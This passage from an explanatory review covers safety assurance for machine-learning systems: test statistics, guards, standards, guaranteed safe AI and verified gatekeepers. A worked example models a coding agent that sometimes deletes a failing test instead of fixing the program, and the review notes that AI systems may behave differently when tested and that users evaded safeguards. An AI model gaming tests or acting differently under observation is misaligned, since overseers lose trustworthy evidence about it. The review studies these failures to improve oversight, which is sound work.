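0.05 · e^(−rn) · (1 − e^(−10rn)) / (0.95 + 0.05 · e^(−rn)).

Even for the worst possible value of r, this is less than 4%, so the program has at least a 96% chance of running for another 10n hours without failure. If the engineer were only 50% confident at the start, the guaranteed chance would be about 60%. With no prior opinion, the rule from Littlewood and Strigini gives only 9%. Most of the 96% therefore comes from the engineer's initial 95% confidence, and little of it from the test.

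Bloomfield and Rushby use this reasoning to justify introducing well-understood systems gradually. If a new aircraft type will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, about 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin with, and each successful year supports operation for another. They do not think the argument works for a neural network alone, since nobody understands how it works well enough to justify the initial confidence.

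Their solution is to add a guard, a simpler program that checks the learned component's actions and overrides dangerous ones. For example, a drone controlled by a neural network can have a conventional navigation system that keeps it within a permitted area. Engineers can analyse the navigation system with established methods, so the safety case for staying within the area needs very few assumptions about the network. Design choices can make guards easier to build. For instance, a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise cyclists.

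On an ordinary road, the guard itself must locate other people, and it may need machine learning to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never established her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications would also have failed to establish it.

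A simpler guard could brake for any object close ahead, whatever it is, but braking prevents only some kinds of accident, and frequent emergency stops are also dangerous. The guard could instead use different sensors and training data from the main system, but engineers would then have to show that the two rarely fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems need both guards around the learned component and evidence about the component itself.

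The two papers therefore differ mainly on how much of the safety case should depend on a measured error rate. A guard makes that rate much less important for the drone, but no available guard removes the need to measure the car's perception errors. Bensalem and colleagues offer a way to state what can be concluded from those measurements. Neither paper shows how to reach a rate of one fatal failure in a billion hours with a learned perception system.

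### Looking for reasons to doubt

A safety case can be persuasive simply because its authors collected only favourable evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) tries to prevent this by requiring a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which weaken the support for it.

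Suppose the safety case for the underwater vehicle claims that the network misidentifies at most 1% of objects. A trial in which it misidentified 30 of 1,000 objects would be a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater might be the fact that all the test images came from a simulator, because the claim could still be true but the images would be weak evidence for it. The developer could respond by testing in a real tank, narrowing the claim or explaining why the remaining doubt is acceptable.

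One proposed measure of confidence counts resolved defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the notation, in which 9|10 means that the developer has resolved nine defeaters out of ten. The count is a useful record of progress but a poor measure of safety, because the unresolved defeater could be a spelling mistake in a test report or the assumption that all camera failures are independent. A careless team could also get a perfect score by identifying only one minor defeater and resolving it.

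Under *Assurance 2.0*, assessors judge whether the argument is sound, the evidence is strong, the developer has searched for defeaters, and any remaining doubts are acceptable. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can express confidence in the whole case. A computed probability can still settle an individual claim in the case.

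The search for defeaters can continue after the system enters service. If a safety case relies on a car keeping one metre away from pedestrians, engineers can record every time it comes closer. Bloomfield and Rushby call such measurements safety performance indicators. UL 4600, the standard that the freight train researchers wanted to use, has extensive requirements for them. An unexpected number of close passes could show, before anyone gets hurt, that the operational profile was wrong.

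### Tests, proofs and assumptions in one argument

Combining different kinds of evidence by hand is slow and easy to get wrong. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that automates part of this work. It builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random driving scenes, such as a car approaching a stopped vehicle in weather drawn from a given distribution.

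In ScenicProver, the engineer describes each component and gives it a contract, which states what the component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. For example, a radar might guarantee an accurate distance if it isn't raining heavily. Support for a contract can come from tests that ScenicProver runs in simulated scenes, a proof that the engineer writes in the proof assistant Lean, or an outside assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification. ScenicProver then combines the contracts into a guarantee for the whole system and produces a safety case that records where each part of the guarantee comes from.

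The case study is a car whose automatic emergency braking combines several sensors. The researchers used manufacturers' guarantees for the radar and laser sensors, and concentrated their tests on the conditions where the outcome was uncertain. With the same computing time, this gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole car under all conditions.

An idealised calculation shows why. Suppose the sensors' guarantees and a proof about the brakes together rule out a crash in 90% of conditions, and the engineer has time for 10,000 simulated runs. If none of them ends in a crash, then at the 95% level:

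testing all conditions: crash probability at most 3/10,000 = 0.0003

testing only the uncertain 10%: crash probability at most 0.1 · 3/10,000 = 0.00003.

The tenfold improvement depends on the manufacturers' guarantees. If a radar guarantee fails in one in 1,000 of the supposedly safe conditions and each failure causes a crash, the failures add 0.0009 to the crash probability, 30 times the calculated bound. The generated safety case shows this dependence, so an assessor can ask the manufacturer for evidence.

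### What aviation authorities ask for

Certification rules for aircraft software already accept some mathematical proofs. DO-178C, the main standard, has a supplement, DO-333, on using formal methods in place of some tests. Both rely on engineers being able to trace each part of a program to a written requirement, which is impossible for the individual weights of a neural network.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a more general proposal for US certification, the Overarching Properties. The developer must show that the specification captures what the system should do, that the implementation meets the specification, and that anything extra in the implementation is harmless. This allows new kinds of evidence, but a perception network still lacks the complete specification that the argument requires. For unmanned aircraft, the industry guideline F3269-17 supports the use of guards.

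The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in use, and proposes gaining experience with lower-risk applications first. It is a plan, so a developer cannot certify a system by complying with it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detailed guidance in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA asks developers to define the conditions of use, manage their training data and give quantified bounds on how well a model will perform on new data. Formal methods are one way to provide evidence of robustness. In November 2025, EASA published draft formal guidance for public consultation as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which does not itself change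 the rules.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been developing a joint standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. The standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, was still a draft in 2025. It covers development, from requirements and data to the trained model and its installation in an aircraft. Under such a standard, formal proofs and statistical tests would both serve as evidence that a model meets its requirements, but engineers would still have to set those requirements.

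### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

As Bensalem and colleagues explain, traditional road vehicle safety standards such as ISO 26262 deal with components that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. For example, ISO 26262 applies to a camera with a broken cable, and ISO 21448 applies when a working neural network fails to recognise an overturned lorry in the camera's images.

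ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this framework to AI in road vehicles. It requires an argument that the AI system is safe enough, supported by evidence that can include statistical tests and formal analysis. It does not set one acceptable error rate for every network, because the right rate depends on what else in the car can prevent an accident. The document is final, but it is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish more quickly than a full international standard and later revise or replace.

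Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't require a formal proof or specify a general limit such as 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. A developer could use a model checker's result as evidence, but would still have to justify the model and the threshold.

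The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as the university admissions software that concerned Hermanns. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Aircraft, cars and trains are largely exempt from the Act's direct requirements, but the EU must take those requirements into account when it writes further rules under each sector's own laws.

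### The gap between practice and need

The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a gap between how developers usually build and evaluate machine-learning systems and what safety engineering requires. Developers try to improve average performance on a set of data, whereas safety engineers have to limit rare failures that cause serious harm. The report calls for research that brings the two fields together.

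The underwater vehicle's detector has an average precision of 0.92, which is respectable in machine learning, but an operator can't tell from that score how often the vehicle will come too close to a gas pipe. To find out, engineers would need images from the actual site, a record of how long the detector's mistakes last, and tests of how the vehicle responds to them. To judge whether the vehicle is safe enough, they would also need the accident record of the divers it is meant to replace.

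## Proposals to give guarantees for general-purpose AI

Each system described so far has a limited task and a requirement that engineers can write down, such as keeping an aircraft on a taxiway. A general-purpose AI system may write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, so its possible effects are much harder to list. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues nevertheless argue that the most capable AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. The paper's 17 authors include Seshia and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex.

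A "guaranteed safe" system, as they define it, needs

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world,
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model,
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the model, for example by a proof or by a bound on the probability of failure.

The braking example has the same structure. The Markov chain is the world model, P≤0.001 [ F crash ] is the specification and the model checker is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues mention PCTL as a possible language for specifications. But the brake's model has five states, whereas the world model for a general assistant has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, including what people do with its answers. The label is also harder to define, because people disagree about which advice counts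 as harmful.

They propose this because they consider testing insufficient. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this. They draw a historical comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. However, bridge engineers could check their theory against thousands of similar bridges.

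### From no guarantee to proof

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts on its own scale, by how much safety the part would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| | Low | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
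| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that another AI system interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can calculate, after a finite time, how much of the range of possibilities it has covered. At level 9, it gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, and this bound is certain to hold in the model. A proof that failure is impossible counts as a bound of zero. A sound model checker therefore reaches level 9. A bound from simulated runs that holds with 95% confidence does not fit any of the levels exactly.

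A high level on one scale cannot make up for a low level on another. If a level 9 verifier proves a property of a level 1 world model, the proof is rigorous but applies only to a simulator that may be inaccurate.

### Training a certificate function

Many of the systems that such a verifier would have to handle have states described by continuous quantities, such as positions and speeds. Engineers can divide the possible states into cells and use an ordinary model checker, but the number of cells grows very quickly with the number of quantities. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need cells. It looks for a certificate, a function on the states whose properties imply that the system meets its requirement.

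Control engineers have long used Lyapunov functions to prove that a machine settles down. A Lyapunov function resembles energy, which falls until the machine comes to rest. When chance affects the system, the function's value may not fall in every run, so the condition applies to its average. A quantity whose expected value never rises from one step to the next is called a supermartingale.

To bound the probability of an accident, a certificate V must satisfy three conditions:

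- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state x,
- V(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state,
- E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) in every safe state x.

If it does, then for a system that starts in state x₀,

P(ever reaching an unsafe state) ≤ V(x₀).

This bound can be proved by freezing each run as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. By the third condition, the average of V over all runs never rises above V(x₀). After any number of steps, V is at least 1 for every frozen run and at least 0 for every other run, so its average is at least the proportion of runs that have become unsafe. That proportion therefore cannot exceed V(x₀). Certificates for Markov decision processes use the same test, but here it must hold in infinitely many states. To prove that a system eventually reaches a goal, engineers use a stricter condition that the expected value must fall by some minimum amount at each step.

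Suppose a robot is working 5 metres from the edge of a platform. Each second it moves one metre away from the edge with probability 0.8 and one metre towards it with probability 0.2. Let d be its distance from the edge, and try certificates of the form V(d) = b^(−d), where b is a number greater than 1. The expected value after one second is

0.8 · b^(−(d+1)) + 0.2 · b^(−(d−1)) = b^(−d) · (0.8/b + 0.2·b),

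so the third condition holds if 0.8/b + 0.2·b is at most 1.

Setting b = 10 would bound the probability of a fall by one in 100,000, but the condition fails at a distance of 1 metre, for instance, where V is 0.1 and its expected next value is 0.208. With b = 3, the expected next value is 0.867 times the current value, so the condition holds everywhere and the probability of a fall is at most 3⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0041, however long the robot works. The best choice is b = 4, which gives a bound of about 0.00098.

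A neural certificate replaces b^(−d) with a network, so training adjusts many weights instead of one number. A program called the learner samples states and trains the network to satisfy the conditions there. The verifier then searches all the states for one that violates a condition, usually with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of formulas. If the verifier finds a violation, the learner adds that state to its samples and retrains the network. If the verifier proves there is none, the certificate is valid, no matter how the learner found it. Abate's group has released FOSSIL, a program that works this way and can train a controller together with its certificate.

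The verifier relies on having the right equations for the system. If the robot actually moves towards the edge with probability 0.3, its probability of falling is about 0.014, more than three times the bound of 0.0041. An engineer who knows only that the probability of moving towards the edge is between 0.1 and 0.3 could use b = 2, which passes for the whole range and gives a bound of 0.031. As in an interval MDP, less knowledge leads to a weaker guarantee.

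Abate says that the field acutely needs methods that scale to complex systems. Checking the third condition is the difficult step, because the solver has to consider the network and the system's motion together in every state. Some researchers, including Abate, have replaced the solver with a statistical test on the training samples. The test scales better and does not require the equations, but the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

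Nobody has equations for how a language model's advice changes what its readers will do, so there is no way to calculate the expected value in the third condition.

### Markov chains from the actions of language-model agents

An engineer without equations for a system can still model it from records of its behavior. For example, a language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by using tools, such as a program that runs tests. The engineer can sort the agent's recorded actions into a few states, count the transitions between them to build a Markov chain, and check the chain with a model checker.

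Suppose that a coding agent has to repair programs and that each run starts with a failed test. The log contains 1,000 failures. The agent responded by editing the program 900 times, asking for help 80 times and deleting the test 20 times. After 40% of the edits the test failed again, and after the rest it passed and the run ended. If asking for help or deleting the test also ends the run, the probability x that the agent eventually deletes the test satisfies

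x = 0.02 + 0.9 · 0.4 · x, so x ≈ 0.031.

Simple counting gives the same figure. Of the 1,000 failures, 360 came after an edit, so the log contains 640 runs, and 20/640 ≈ 0.031. The chain is more useful for predicting behavior in other circumstances. On harder tasks, where the test fails again after 80% of edits, the chain predicts that the agent will delete the test in 0.02/(1 − 0.72), or about 7%, of runs.

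That prediction assumes the agent's next action depends only on the latest failure. An agent that never deleted a test after its first or second failure, but did so 16% of the time from the third failure on, would produce almost the same totals in the log. On the harder tasks, it would delete the test in about 22% of runs, three times as often as predicted. As with the taxiing aircraft, the engineer can add earlier failures to the state, but then needs more data to cover each state. A new version of the language model, or even a change to its instructions, may also make the old counts obsolete.

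*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on the formal verification of agents' plans. Only runtime monitoring, which checks actions as the agent takes them, has reached production use, and its guarantees cover one step or a short sequence. In one of the studies, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. A blocked agent still has to do something else, and its remaining actions can together lead to a bad result, as they can with a shield that limits the risk of each action.

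### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The programme initially aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a verified layer that checks the AI system's proposed actions.

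ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. It announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would expand its mathematical tools instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use them. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, this meant cancelling the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI. The second phase of that work would have run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, according to the *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call*. ARIA reports that Dalrymple later became a technical adviser.

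In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann gives two reasons for the change. General AI models had improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The tools include a common mathematical language for models that combine, for example, differential equations, Markov processes and neural networks. Another project is a database of models and proofs that can reject new entries without a valid proof. The programme also funds research on how people can review specifications and on who should decide which risks are acceptable. One kind of specification would limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For instance, if a power grid has a 2%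 chance of a blackout this winter, a plan with a 1.5% chance could be acceptable even though it is far from safe in absolute terms.

The thesis describes aims and open questions but does not report a guarantee for any general-purpose AI system. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and in May 2026 ARIA had not yet allocated some of the money for applications. As evidence that verification can work in practice, Ammann cites an earlier US military programme in which verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a helicopter. This shows that verified software can resist attack, which is easier to establish than that an AI system's advice will do no harm.

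### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* acknowledges that guaranteed safe AI resembles the computer models that structural engineers use to calculate the forces in a building, but says it goes far beyond them because researchers hope to derive very strong proofs from its models. The essay argues that physics, chemistry and biology do not have anything like complete sets of symbolic rules for such proofs.

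Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the known laws of physics appear to be completely accurate in the conditions where today's AI systems operate, so a world model could in principle consist of approximations proved consistent with those laws. They accept that the computation would be immense, and that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to measure. Much of what people fear from advanced AI, including new pathogens, also depends on such measurements, which bring back all the problems of sparse and unrepresentative data.

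One proposal for handling human behaviour is to leave people's choices open, as in a Markov decision process, and require the system to be safe whatever people do. This has the same problem as a traffic model in which any car may swerve at any moment. Some reader will misuse almost any useful answer, so the system could give almost none of them, and ruling out unlikely human responses requires data about people.

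They also suggest including the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps in the model, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, this gives only 0.37. The true probability may be much higher, since many errors in a model are harmless, but the calculation does not show that. A guarantee of 0.99 over 10,000 steps needs an ε of about one in a million. By the rule for trials without failure, showing that ε is this small at the 95% level would take about three million independent steps in which the model was right. Those steps would also have to resemble the ones the system will face in future, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations.

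They also reply that an AI system can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would itself show that accurate world models are possible. But a planner needs only one plan that works and can avoid the parts of the world it predicts badly, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome, including those in the parts that nobody predicts well. The planner's knowledge might also be stored in a network's weights, where no one could audit it.

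Their stronger, more general point is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Suppose engineers prove an agent harmless on the assumption that its test environment has no internet connection. If someone has left a connection open, the proof does not apply, but an inspector who reads the assumption knows to check for one.

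Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark, two of the co-authors, would begin with technology designed to be verifiable. In their proposal, which Dalrymple and colleagues summarise, engineers first prove that simple sensors, memory devices and processors meet their specifications, then combine them into larger systems. Early products could include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. This largely avoids the objection about complete world models, because a lock needs a much smaller world model than a general assistant does.

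How much it avoids depends on the product. Another suggested product is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A proof that the machine rejects every sequence on a list would be feasible and useful, but proving that every sequence it accepts is harmless would require a model of human biology. A proof that a program never corrupts its own memory does little to show whether its ordinary requests could trigger an unknown fault in someone else's database. Protecting computers and laboratories from attack also does not show that the AI system itself will act safely, so this narrower aim leaves much of the original problem unsolved.

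### Cheaper proofs

AI has made the proofs themselves much easier to obtain. Earlier verified systems such as seL4 took teams of experts years to build. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist, directing a group of AI agents on evenings and weekends, verified a theorem from 1990 by computer and submitted a chip design based on that work within weeks. The paper concludes that verification now saves more effort than it takes, but does not claim that others would get the same result. A specialist in formal methods is better able than most people to notice when the agents have proved the wrong thing.

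Easily produced proofs are useful even if nobody trusts the AI that writes them, because a small checker can reject false ones, as with the certificates for model checkers. A mistaken or dishonest AI system wastes time but cannot get a false theorem accepted.

But the checker cannot verify that the theorem is the one people need. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* notes that a proof connects a program to its specification but leaves the connection between the specification and the world unproved. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that when programs translate ordinary language into formal requirements, the formulas usually have correct grammar but often have the wrong meaning. For example, a program might translate "never delete a file without permission" as "no deletions until the user gives permission". An agent that gets permission to delete one file and then deletes all of them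 satisfies this formula, and a proof that it does would be valid.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build verified software for running language models on shared servers. The specification for this software is unusually clear. An exact mathematical formula defines how a model calculates the next word from its weights and the preceding text, so engineers can state what the server should compute. They can also require that it keep one customer's queries separate from another's. Faults in this software could affect many businesses and governments, so the work is worthwhile whether or not anyone can verify the language model itself.

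If Keystone succeeds, a hospital could be confident that the server runs its chosen language model correctly and does not leak patients' questions. The model might still recommend a dangerous dose, and the verified server would correctly compute and deliver that answer. To prove that the model never recommends a dangerous dose, someone would have to specify a safe dose for every patient and model how doctors use the answer. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine with particular care.
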